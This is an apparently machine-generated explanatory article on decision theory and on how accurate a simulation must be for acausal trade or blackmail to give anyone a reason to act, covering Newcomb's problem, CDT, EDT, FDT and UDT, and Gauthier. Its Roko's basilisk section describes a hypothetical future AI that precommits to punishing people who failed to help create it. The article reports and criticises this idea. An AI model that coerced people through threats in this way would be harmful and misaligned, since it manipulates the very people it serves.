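# How accurate a simulation of a person must be to matter for acausal trade and blackmail

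## Acausal trade, acausal blackmail and the part simulation plays

Acausal trade is hypothetical cooperation between two parties who cannot contact or affect each other. Each acts on a prediction of what the other does. Acausal blackmail is a threat that works through the same mutual prediction, without any message. Both ideas come from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence.

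The parties exchange no messages, so each can rely only on its model of the other. A perfect model would clearly be good enough, unlike a hopeless one. The models that people might have of distant minds, or that distant minds might have of people, presumably fall somewhere in between, and whether a supposed deal or threat gives anyone a reason to act depends on how accurate they are.

### A deal between strangers

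*The Hour I First Believed*, a partly joking April Fools' Day post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a short example of acausal trade. Two superintelligent AIs exist in separate universes. One wants to protect sentient beings and the other wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Each can work out from first principles what the other's universe contains. The paperclip maker spares a small, young civilisation in its own universe, and in exchange the protector turns an uninhabited star in its universe into paperclips. Neither ever sees the other's half of the bargain. Each keeps its own half because it predicts that the other will reciprocate and expects the other to have predicted its behaviour too.

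In acausal trade, prediction has to take the place of contracts. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *acausal trade*, the parties cannot count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. The entry argues that cheating at the last moment would still fail, because a sufficiently intelligent partner would have foreseen it and withheld its own half of the trade. This argument depends on how accurate the prediction is. If the partner would forecast the same thing whether or not the other party cheats, the other party loses nothing by cheating.

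Definitions of acausal trade do not always include this condition. According to *Acausal trade*, an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), each party can benefit "by predicting what the other wants and doing it". Earlier versions of the entry required the parties to predict each other's decisions "sufficiently accurately" to benefit one another. The newer wording drops this harder requirement. A person can know what a stranger wants without knowing whether the stranger would return a favour.

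Acausal blackmail works like acausal trade, but with a threatened harm in place of the benefit. LessWrong's wiki page on Roko's basilisk, an episode from 2010, gives an example with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob is a program that will run after Alice has chosen whether to leave him a large sum of money. He will do things she likes if she left the money and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly, so she knows about the threat before he exists, even though he has sent her nothing.

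By the time Bob runs, though, Alice has either paid or not paid. Punishing her uses resources and doesn't change what she did. From here on, "follow-through" means spending resources to carry out a promise or threat after the behaviour it was meant to influence is already settled. A Bob who cared only about the effects of his acts would not follow through, and Alice would notice this when reading his code. The threat therefore works only if Bob really would punish her and Alice can tell that he would.

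Better models can support threats as well as trade. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) analyses players who watch simulations of themselves playing the same game, in which the simulated players watch further simulations. If each player cooperates as long as no simulated opponent defects, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone. But a player can adapt the same rule for extortion, for example by insisting that the other accept a lopsided outcome whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

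### Newcomb's problem and the replica

Two older puzzles isolate the role of the forecast. The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if the forecast was that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four possible results:

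| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether or not the opaque box contains $1 million. Yet agents who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million, while agents who take both usually get $1,000.

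The other puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the opponent is a replica who reasons exactly as the player does but sits in a separate room. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. These are the same sums as in the table, with the replica's choice in place of the forecast.

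Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his view, Newcomb's problem requires only that the million dollars depend on a process that could predict the agent's choice and that the choice cannot influence. Nobody has to make a prediction. Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence", meaning that one puts a replica of the agent in a replica of the agent's predicament and sees what it does. José Luis Bermúdez has since disputed that the two problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended the claim. Even if Bermúdez is right, both puzzles contain the feature that acausal trade relies on, a match between two choices that neither choice causes.

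Lewis thought a replica of a person could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation. Some replicas predict better than others, but he pointed out that with these sums, even a process slightly better than chance is enough to produce the puzzle. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) likewise treats the belief that such problems require a perfect predictor as a common misconception. The accuracy required still depends on what the parties stand to gain and lose, so slight accuracy may not support every deal.

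### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best causal effects. Its followers take both boxes because the closed box's contents are already fixed, so taking both gets them an extra $1,000 whether or not the money is there. They defect against the replica for the same reason, even though they expect it to defect too. Lewis said he would take the thousand however reliable the predictor and however close the likeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of CDT add that a person who expects to face Newcomb's problem would be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box. They still hold that taking one box is a mistake.

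Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who learns it has taken only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. An agent who learns it has taken both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An agent following EDT therefore takes only the closed box. The same reasoning favours cooperating with the replica, because its choice will very likely match the agent's.

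Functional decision theory (FDT) gives those answers for a different reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed. They compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which display the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, or, more plainly, logical dependence. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines the predictor's model of it taking both, and therefore imagines the closed box empty. So it takes one box, and it cooperates with the replica. On their account, an imperfect model weakens the dependence but does not eliminate it.

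Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines a policy as a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a policy of taking one box looks more profitable than taking two, and cooperating with replicas beats defecting against them. UDT therefore gives the same answers as EDT and FDT on both puzzles.

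UDT differs from EDT in cases like the one Wei Dai used when he proposed the theory in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that has just seen heads can only lose by paying, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse. Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average if the predictor is perfect, so a follower of UDT pays. Dai's agent has to look inside the predictor and estimate its accuracy before paying.

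The disagreement between CDT and its rivals is unresolved. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who criticises FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that people who take one box usually end up richer but still considers them irrational, since taking both guarantees an extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a choice any agent is free to make, whatever their reasoning. The dispute matters for acausal trade because readers who side with Schwarz have little reason to bargain with a party they cannot affect, however good the models on either side, except perhaps where they suspect that they are the simulation. Accuracy starts to matter once one gives some credence to a theory on which a match between two parties' choices counts even if neither choice causes the other.

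### Three ways to forecast an agent

Simulation is the most literal way to predict somebody, but it is not the only way, though discussions of acausal trade often treat it as if it were. A predictor with a copy of the agent's decision process runs the copy and sees what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies this case for software, where one agent has another's source code and can give up some of its payoff to run it and learn the other's move before choosing its own. *The Hour I First Believed* describes a human version, in which two players sit in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer holding a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each player mentally proposes a deal, then checks the simulation to see whether the other accepts and would stick to it.

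A predictor can also fit a model to behaviour without copying the agent. It observes what the agent, or people like the agent, did in comparable situations, and extrapolates. Newcomb's problem allows this, since Yudkowsky and Soares let the predictor's representation be a computer simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper. People ordinarily predict each other this way. A shopkeeper can trust a regular customer to pay next week without simulating the customer's brain. But a fitted model may go wrong as soon as the situation differs from those it was based on, and a bargain with an unseen superintelligence differs from nearly everything people have done.

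Given an agent's source code, or enough true facts about how it decides, a predictor may also be able to prove that the agent will cooperate under certain conditions, without running it at all. This avoids the infinite regress in mutual simulation, where a full simulation of an opponent has to contain the opponent's simulation of the simulator, which contains another simulation of the opponent, and so on. *Acausal normalcy* points out that two agents can write arguments about each other that end this regress, using much less computation. But a proof covers only agents who satisfy its premises, and nobody has the source code for a human being.

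A running copy of a person has to reproduce their decision process, while a fitted model only has to predict their choice and may work nothing like the person internally. Evidence that one kind of model can't be built is therefore not necessarily evidence that the others can't.

### Roko's post and what became of it

These questions might have stayed among decision theorists if a user called Roko had not published a post on LessWrong in July 2010. Roko considered a future superintelligent AI built to pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", a term from LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for what human goals might become with moral progress. Roko suggested that such an AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them, because the prospect of punishment would raise donations and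 bring the AI about sooner. He thought it would single out people who had considered the argument, since they had a better chance of mentally simulating the AI's source code. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

Yudkowsky responded with an angry comment, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from the site for several years. Outsiders naturally inferred that the site's members really believed in the danger. An editor on RationalWiki, a wiki that covered the affair, wrote that they did, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* described them as "freaked out". Many later accounts repeated the claim, often adding that the argument was a way to raise money.

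Commenters on LessWrong promptly rejected Roko's argument, mainly because they thought an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for their past decisions. According to the LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Roko offered the argument as a reason never to build that kind of AI, not to solicit donations. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the developers' door, he replied that he was on the mob's side. Yudkowsky later wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right. He had deleted Roko's post because he feared that some unknown variant of the argument might be harmful and saw no benefit to anyone in reading it.

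Most of this comes from LessWrong itself, which has an interest in the matter, and the ban made independent evidence hard to collect. Some people took the idea seriously. Roko mentioned one person who had suffered nightmares over it, and the LessWrong user Gwern said that "only a few" took it very seriously. But reports that the belief was widespread cited only the moderation as evidence, and deleting a post is poor evidence that the moderators believed it.

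Roko's detail about who would be singled out concerned how well a person could model the AI. Yudkowsky replied that he doubted anyone on Earth, himself included, knew enough about such an AI to be open to its blackmail. In the earlier example, Alice had Bob's exact source code, which is far more than any human has of a machine that does not yet exist. The threatener's model of the person matters too, because a threatener has nothing to gain by threatening if its forecast of the person does not vary with what that person would do. Assessing any claimed deal or threat therefore requires asking how accurately each party must model the other.

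## How to work out the accuracy a deal requires

The accuracy a deal requires depends on how much a person gives up and how much they could gain. Suppose a person can pay $200 in the hope that a distant party will do something worth $1,000 to that person. The distant party cannot see whether the person pays, so it relies on a model of the person and provides the benefit if the model predicts payment.

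Whether paying makes sense depends on two probabilities. Call h the chance that the model forecasts payment if the person pays, and f the chance that it forecasts payment if the person refuses. With c for the cost and g for the value of the benefit, the person can expect h × g − c from paying and f × g from refusing. Paying comes out ahead when

(h − f) × g > c, or equivalently h − f > c/g.

The difference h − f is the model's discrimination, D, which measures how much the forecast varies with the choice. D has to exceed c/g.

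In the example, the threshold is 0.2. If the model forecasts payment 70% of the time when the person pays and 40% of the time when the person refuses, D is 0.3. Paying is then worth $500 on average and refusing $400. If f rises from 40% to 55%, D falls to 0.15 and refusing is worth $550, so the person does better to refuse. The model still identifies payers as well as before, but it now forecasts payment for too many people who refuse.

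If the model makes both kinds of error equally often, its accuracy is the same for payers and refusers, and D is twice the accuracy minus 1. The accuracy must then exceed (1 + c/g)/2, which is 60% here. The threshold is 75% for a deal that costs half of what it returns, and 95% for one that costs nine-tenths. If the cost equals the return, there is no reason to pay even if the model is perfect.

This assumes that the other side always delivers when the forecast is favourable. If it delivers only half the time, the effective value of g halves and the threshold doubles. The same arithmetic applies to a threat, where g is the harm the person avoids if the model forecasts compliance.

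Trade also requires a second calculation, for the partner. The partner has a reason to give something up only if the person's forecast of the partner varies enough with what the partner does. If each side gives up 2 and receives 10, each side's model of the other needs a D above 0.2. An excellent model on one side cannot make up for a worthless one on the other, because a partner that knows the person would act the same whatever it does has no reason to deliver, and the person then has nothing to gain by delivering either.

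Followers of CDT reject the whole calculation. Because paying does not cause the forecast, they use the same probability of a favourable forecast whether they consider paying or refusing. Someone who puts it at 60% expects $400 from paying and $600 from refusing. Paying leaves them $200 worse off whatever probability they use. EDT uses h and f unchanged, while FDT and UDT count only some kinds of match between forecast and choice.

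### Newcomb's problem and Lewis's average

In Newcomb's problem, the agent gives up $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000, so D only has to exceed 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, it has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

Lewis gave this figure in his 1979 paper without assuming equal error rates. He averaged the agent's degree of belief that the process will predict correctly if the agent takes the thousand with the corresponding degree of belief if the agent leaves it. The rival views of rationality disagree when this average exceeds (1 + c/g)/2. Since the average equals (1 + D)/2, his condition is equivalent to D > c/g.

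A predictor can meet the threshold even if it is much more accurate about one choice than the other. If it correctly forecasts 90% of the agents who leave the thousand but only 20% of those who take it, the average of the two rates is 55% and D is 0.1, a hundred times the threshold.

The ratio c/g compares values, which may not be proportional to dollars. Lewis noted that the threshold rises somewhat if extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If the million is worth only a hundred times as much as the thousand, the required accuracy is 50.5%. He also noted that accuracy can fall short of the threshold if the other prisoner is too unlike the agent, if both tend to choose at random, or if the thousand is worth too much compared with the million. In such cases EDT and CDT both recommend defecting.

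The coin-toss case that Wei Dai used to introduce UDT also has such a threshold. Heads and tails are equally likely, so a policy of paying the $100 is worthwhile when D exceeds 100/10,000, or 0.01. In the version from *The Hour I First Believed*, God asks for $5 and offers $1,000,000, so the threshold falls to 0.000005. As g grows, the threshold approaches zero, so a large enough promised reward can seem to make almost any model accurate enough.

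### A replica with less generous payoffs

The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are unusually favourable. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the other gets 0. A person plays against a replica that makes the same choice as the person with probability m, whether the person cooperates or defects.

A person who cooperates can expect 10m. A person who defects can expect 1 × m + 15 × (1 − m), or 15 − 14m. Cooperating is better when 24m exceeds 15, so the replica has to match the person's choice more than 62.5% of the time. This threshold is much higher than 50.05%, though still far below the accuracy of a perfect copy.

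D alone does not determine whether the person should cooperate in this game, because the person gives up 5 by cooperating if the replica cooperates but only 1 if it defects. If h and f are now the chances that the replica cooperates when the person cooperates and when the person defects, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 10h > 1 + 14f.

Suppose h is 60% and f is 30%. Cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5.2, so the person should cooperate. If h is 90% and f is 60%, D is still 0.3, but cooperating is worth 9 and defecting 9.4, so the person should defect. The answer changes because defecting gains more against a replica that cooperates, and this replica is more likely to cooperate whatever the person does. The simple condition D > c/g is exact only when defecting gains the same amount whatever the other side does, as in Lewis's version, where it always adds $1,000.

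### People who can partly read each other

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) derive a similar condition for ordinary encounters. They consider a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. The player intends to cooperate and believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. He also believes that if he switched to defection, the other would notice with probability α and defect too.

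Switching therefore lowers the chance that the other cooperates from β to (1 − α)β. The player expects βb − c if he cooperates and (1 − α)βb if he defects, so he should cooperate if and only if αβb is at least c. Here αβ is D and b is g. D cannot exceed β, even if others notice every defection. If the player thinks others cooperate only 20% of the time, the benefit must be at least five times the cost for him to cooperate.

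Unlike a distant model, Capraro and Halpern's players can give themselves away, for example by looking guilty. That is a causal channel, so CDT can recommend cooperation here too. But Capraro and Halpern use the idea to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments over computers, where nobody can see them. They suggest that people bring in beliefs from everyday life that are arguably inappropriate in this setting. Cooperation in such experiments does rise with the benefit and fall with the cost, as the condition predicts. This is evidence of how readable people think they are, which may be quite different from how readable they are.

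In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked how people's ability to read each other's dispositions affects which dispositions do best. "Straightforward maximizers" defect whenever they would benefit from it. "Constrained maximizers" cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else. If people could read each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximizers would prosper because only they would find partners. If nobody could read anyone's disposition, straightforward maximizers would exploit constrained maximizers. Gauthier thought real people were "translucent", somewhere between these extremes.

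*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out his condition for translucent agents, using the essay version of his argument. The condition depends on the payoffs and three probabilities:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, he fails to recognise the other but the other recognises and exploits him.
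- r is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the population is a constrained maximizer.

With the payoffs of 10, 1, 15 and 0, everyone can count on 1 from mutual defection as a baseline. A constrained maximizer gains 9 more with probability rp and loses 1 with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximizer gains 14 more with probability rq. Constraint pays better when

9rp − (1 − r)q > 14rq.

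If half the population are constrained maximizers, p has to be more than 1.67 times q. If only one person in a hundred is, p has to be more than about 12.6 times q, and once q passes 8%, even certain recognition between constrained maximizers is not enough. For general payoffs, scaled so that a lone defector gets 1 and an exploited cooperator 0, let u be the payoff from mutual defection and v the payoff from mutual cooperation. Gauthier's condition is then

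p/q > (1 − u)/(v − u) + (1 − r)u / [r(v − u)].

So a person deciding whether to become a cooperator needs to know how many cooperators there are and how well they recognise each other. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) refined the model to allow for accidental exploitation, but argued that the case for constraint is defective. On this criticism, the case may hold only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing their dispositions strategically, nobody can take r as given. The criticism also applies to acausal trade, where a possible partner is deciding what policy to follow too.

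### Why headline accuracy misleads

Suppose that 95% of people would refuse a deal. A model that always predicts refusal is right for 95% of people, but its D is zero because it makes the same prediction for those who would accept. Lewis's average weights the two choices equally, so this model scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

The table compares four models of 1,000 people, of whom 50 pay and 950 refuse.

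| Model | Forecasts payment for payers | Forecasts payment for refusers | Accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts refusal | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | 0 |
| Rarely forecasts payment | 5 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.5% | 0.10 |
| Recognises most payers | 40 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 95.2% | 0.76 |
| Recognises most payers but has many false alarms | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 80% | 0.60 |

Three of the models have almost the same accuracy but support very different deals. With the model that rarely forecasts payment, there is a reason to pay only if the benefit is more than ten times the cost. With the model that recognises most payers and raises few false alarms, a benefit of about 1.3 times the cost is enough. The model with 80% accuracy has six times the D of the most accurate model.

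An accuracy figure can also measure the wrong probability. The condition uses the probability of the forecast given the choice. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) states the Newcomb predictor's accuracy this way, using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's framework for cases where the likelihood of a state depends on the act. But it is also natural to judge a forecaster by the probability of the choice given the forecast, such as the share of people forecast to refuse who then refused.

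The usual reference for this distinction is Isaac Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted in 1978). Someone told only that a predictor is nearly always right doesn't know which of the two probabilities is high, and one can be high while the other is low.

The model that rarely forecasts payment shows how much they can differ. Everyone whose payment it forecasts does pay, and 95% of those whose refusal it forecasts do refuse. But it misses 45 of the 50 payers, so someone who pays has only a 10% chance of receiving anything. The model with many false alarms forecasts payment for 230 people, of whom only 40 pay. It is still better for someone deciding whether to pay, because paying raises their chance of the benefit from 20% to 80%.

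Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also trace the difficulty in Newcomb's problem to details the story leaves open. They argue that the two conflicting recommendations assume different probabilistic relations between the choice and the prediction. The agent cannot tell which relation holds from a reported success rate alone.

Even with the right conditional probabilities, D can make a model look better than it is when it pools different kinds of people. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 90% of people pay in the first but only 10% in the second. The model uses only each person's group, so it predicts that everyone in the first will pay and nobody in the second will. Its accuracy across the whole population is 90% and its D is 0.8, but its D within each group is zero.

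People who know which group they belong to already know what the model will forecast for them, whichever choice they make, so by this calculation they have no reason to pay. The D that matters to a person is what remains after accounting for everything they already know about themselves. Any measured accuracy for predictions of human choices needs the same correction before anyone can use it in the formula.

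### Whether the simulation has to be perfect

*The Hour I First Believed*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, assumes much greater accuracy than these thresholds require. His two players simulate each other's brains perfectly, and his superintelligences predict other universes exactly. The players don't need to trust each other, because one who has seen a perfect copy of the other keep the deal already knows that the original will.

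Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that this kind of trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. Heinen claims that a perfectly simulated universe would be qualitatively identical to a real one, and so would be real itself. Alexander assumes that real universes cannot communicate, but an AI has to observe its simulation in order to trade, and Heinen counts this observation as communication. So, on Heinen's argument, the AI cannot use a perfect simulation without violating Alexander's assumption.

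The mistake in this argument is to treat a copy as its original. Alexander's assumption rules out contact between the AI and a distant universe, but not between the AI and a computation on its own hardware, however closely that computation resembles the distant universe. Interacting with the computation does not put the AI in contact with the universe it resembles.

Heinen also points out that what the AI sees in the simulation would influence it and divert it from its original path. This is a more serious difficulty, because the partner has to predict what the AI will be like after it has looked. If both sides rely on full simulations, they face the regress of simulations within simulations again, though the regress is an obstacle only to prediction by full simulation.

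Heinen argues that even a slight deviation would make a simulation diverge from the universe it simulates. The mismatch would grow over time, and nobody could detect it without observing the other universe. A simple intelligence would also lag behind when it simulated a more complex one. The traders would therefore need to agree on a limit to complexity, but they could not do that unless they were already able to trade.

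This part of the argument requires more accuracy than the threshold does. A deal needs D to exceed c/g, which can be far below 1, and the simulation only has to get the relevant choice right. A simulated trader could differ from the original in a billion details and still accept the same deals. Alexander's own proposal does not always depend on exact copies either. Before his superintelligences join their pact, they calculate "the most likely distribution of superintelligences in foreign universes".

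Lewis observed that a prediction may take place before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice cannot affect it. A slow simulation can therefore finish after the choice without losing any discrimination, if the simulator still has time to act on the result. A simple intelligence may lack the computing power to finish at all, but that would limit particular traders and would not imply that all traders share the same limit.

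Accumulating error is a better objection, and it succeeds when a simulation runs for enough steps to push D below the deal's threshold. Suppose a simulation would forecast the choice perfectly if nothing went wrong, but each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deviation that makes the final forecast independent of the choice. After n steps, D is 0.999 to the power n. A deal with a threshold of 0.1 remains worthwhile for up to 2,301 steps. With Newcomb's threshold of 0.001, the limit is 6,904 steps, so a threshold a hundred times lower allows only three times as many steps.

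If errors behave like this, a simulation that starts at the birth of a universe could lose all useful discrimination long before it reaches the trader. Heinen would then be right about that simulation, but the conclusion would not extend to a model that starts with the agent shortly before the choice, or to one whose small errors usually leave the choice unchanged. For instance, an agent who firmly refuses may still refuse even if many of the events leading up to the choice are different.

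Heinen's point about detection is harder to answer. Lewis's probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, and a trader that never sees the other universe cannot check them against a record of forecasts and choices. It could test its methods on agents it can observe, or rerun a simulation with small changes and see how often the choice flips. The results would apply to the distant agent only if that agent resembled the ones in the tests. A person considering a deal with an unseen party has even less evidence, since they see neither the model nor its past forecasts. They have to estimate D from assumptions about who might be modelling them and how.

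## What kind of likeness each decision theory asks for

A model that forecasts people's choices correctly 80% of the time could work in very different ways. A "rough copy" runs an approximate version of a person's reasoning and predicts the choice it reaches. A "trait reader" checks the person for a trait, such as a gene, that is more common among people who choose one way than the other.

Suppose a person can pay $200 in the hope of a $1,000 benefit. If the trait reader and the rough copy are each right about 80% of payers and 80% of refusers, each has a D of 0.6, three times what the deal requires. Followers of CDT ignore both models unless they suspect that they are themselves the copy. EDT and FDT can disagree about the trait reader, and FDT's verdict on the rough copy depends on an unresolved question in the theory.

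### Evidential decision theory and the tickle reply

EDT starts by treating the two models alike. With either one, paying is worth $600 on average and refusing $200, so paying is $400 better. A perfect copy has no special status under EDT. With these payoffs, the advantage of paying is $800 for a perfect model and falls by $20 for each percentage point of accuracy lost, to $780 at 99% and zero at 60%.

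But a model's D can shrink once people account for what they know about themselves. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this point in the 1980s to defend EDT, an argument now called the tickle defence. Suppose the trait makes people pay by giving them an urge to pay. A person can notice the urge (the "tickle") before choosing. Paying then gives them no further evidence about whether they have the trait.

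For example, suppose half of all people have the trait, and the urge occurs in 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. People with the urge pay 87.5% of the time and people without it 12.5% of the time, whether or not they have the trait. Then 80% of people with the trait pay and 20% of the others do, so a model that predicts from the trait alone is right 80% of the time. But someone who feels the urge has a 90% chance of having the trait whether they pay or refuse. Paying is worth $700 to them and refusing $900. For someone without the urge, paying is worth −$100 and refusing $100. Everyone does better to refuse, because the trait reader's D, which is 0.6 across the whole population, is zero among people who all have the urge and among people who all lack it.

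This only works if people can notice every way the trait affects their choice. If it subtly changes how they weigh reasons, some correlation may remain after introspection, and that correlation still matters under EDT. People disagree about how often this happens. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, have argued convincingly that the medical cases in which EDT supposedly goes wrong would have to be highly unusual.

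Self-knowledge removes less of the correlation with a rough copy than with the trait reader. A person who feels inclined to pay doesn't yet know whether they will think of an objection in the next minute. If the copy is good enough, the same objection will probably occur to it too. A copy so rough that it captures only the initial inclination is no better than the trait reader, since the person already knows that inclination.

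In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) use a case called XOR Blackmail, which they consider immune to the tickle defence. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she will refuse. Once she gets the letter, paying would be strong evidence that her house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying.

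But paying doesn't change whether the house has termites. If one house in ten is infested and the predictor is perfect, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average, and people who would refuse lose $100,000. The payers' houses are infested just as often, and payers without termites also lose the $1,000 payment. The predictor's model of her is excellent, but it only affects whether she gets the letter. For Soares and Levinstein, a correlation gives someone a reason to act only if it runs through something that depends on the decision.

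### Functional decision theory and shared computation

Soares and Levinstein's alternative, functional decision theory (FDT), counts a match that the choice does not cause only if it comes from logical dependence, where the model runs the person's decision algorithm on the same input. Levinstein and Soares (2020), the version of the paper published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, also relies on logical dependence.

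The theories differ in the probability they assign to a state of the world s when a person considers an act a:

- EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of s given that the person does a.
- CDT uses P(s | do(act = a)), the probability of s if someone set the act to a and left everything that doesn't causally depend on it alone.
- FDT uses P(s | do(output = a)), the probability of s if someone set the algorithm's output to a, which changes every other run of the algorithm as well.

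Soares and Levinstein illustrate the difference with a case from Ahmed. Death has predicted whether a person will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait in the predicted city. The person values survival at $1,000. For $1, they can buy a truly random coin to pick the city. Death can predict whether they buy the coin but not how it lands, even with a perfect copy of their reasoning. CDT treats Death's location as fixed, so at least one city looks worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth only $499. Under FDT, choosing either city is worth nothing because Death's model makes the same choice. The coin is still worth $499, so the person should buy it.

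In the $200 deal, FDT gives the trait reader no weight. Changing the output of a person's decision algorithm wouldn't change their genes, so under FDT they should refuse. FDT presumably gives the rough copy some weight, since changing the output would probably change the forecast.

But some traits depend on the algorithm. Soares and Levinstein discuss a button that kills all psychopaths. The person offered it is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and would much rather live. If being a psychopath just means being disposed to act in certain ways, then imagining pressing the button means imagining being a psychopath, so the trait depends logically on the choice. A model that detects someone's trustworthiness might count under FDT for the same reason, but one that detects a gene correlated with trustworthiness would not.

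William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that FDT is undermined by ignoring traits that merely correlate with an agent's choice. Soares and Levinstein infer from a predictor's accuracy that it must be using a procedure similar to the agent's. MacAskill replies that a predictor in Newcomb's problem could rely on other evidence. It might know only the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. It might know what the agent did in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to make it harder to leave behind. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem, even though the appeal of taking one box was a main motivation for the theory.

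Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT, replied to the critique. He agreed that existing versions of the theory take both boxes more often than he would like, but he was not sure that anyone should take one box against a predictor who knows only their nationality. He also suggested that some logical dependence might remain. Suppose an agent takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots grew up with. If the agent's reasoning had come out differently, those 10% might have chosen differently too, though this might not be enough to change the forecast.

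MacAskill answers that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Someone persuaded by the fact that one-boxers end up rich has no obvious reason to care whether the predictor ran a simulation. Demski's concession weakens the case for acausal trade, because a distant party could predict humans quite accurately from past behaviour and group membership and still give a follower of FDT little reason to deal with it.

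Logical dependence also requires the person and the simulation to receive the same input. In MacAskill's best-known case, a long-dead predictor simulated a person choosing between two boxes. It put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that they would take the right one. Taking the right box costs $100. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The person can see the bomb on the left, and a note explains that the predictor expected them to take the right box. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because if the algorithm's output were "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb. A commenter pointed out that this depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box and took it, the person who now sees a bomb has a different input, so they can take the right box without implying anything about what the simulation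 did.

That reply works for only one version of the case. If the simulation saw the bomb too, FDT's defenders have to accept the result. Demski does, arguing that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as deadlocked.

Demski thinks UDT avoids some of these difficulties, because it is well defined for any problem that can be drawn as a single-player decision tree. But whoever draws the tree must first decide whether the model's forecast follows from the player's policy or is a matter of chance. With a perfect simulation, the forecast clearly follows from the policy, and with a gene test it doesn't. With a rough copy, it is unclear how to draw the tree.

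### From perfect twins to imperfect ones

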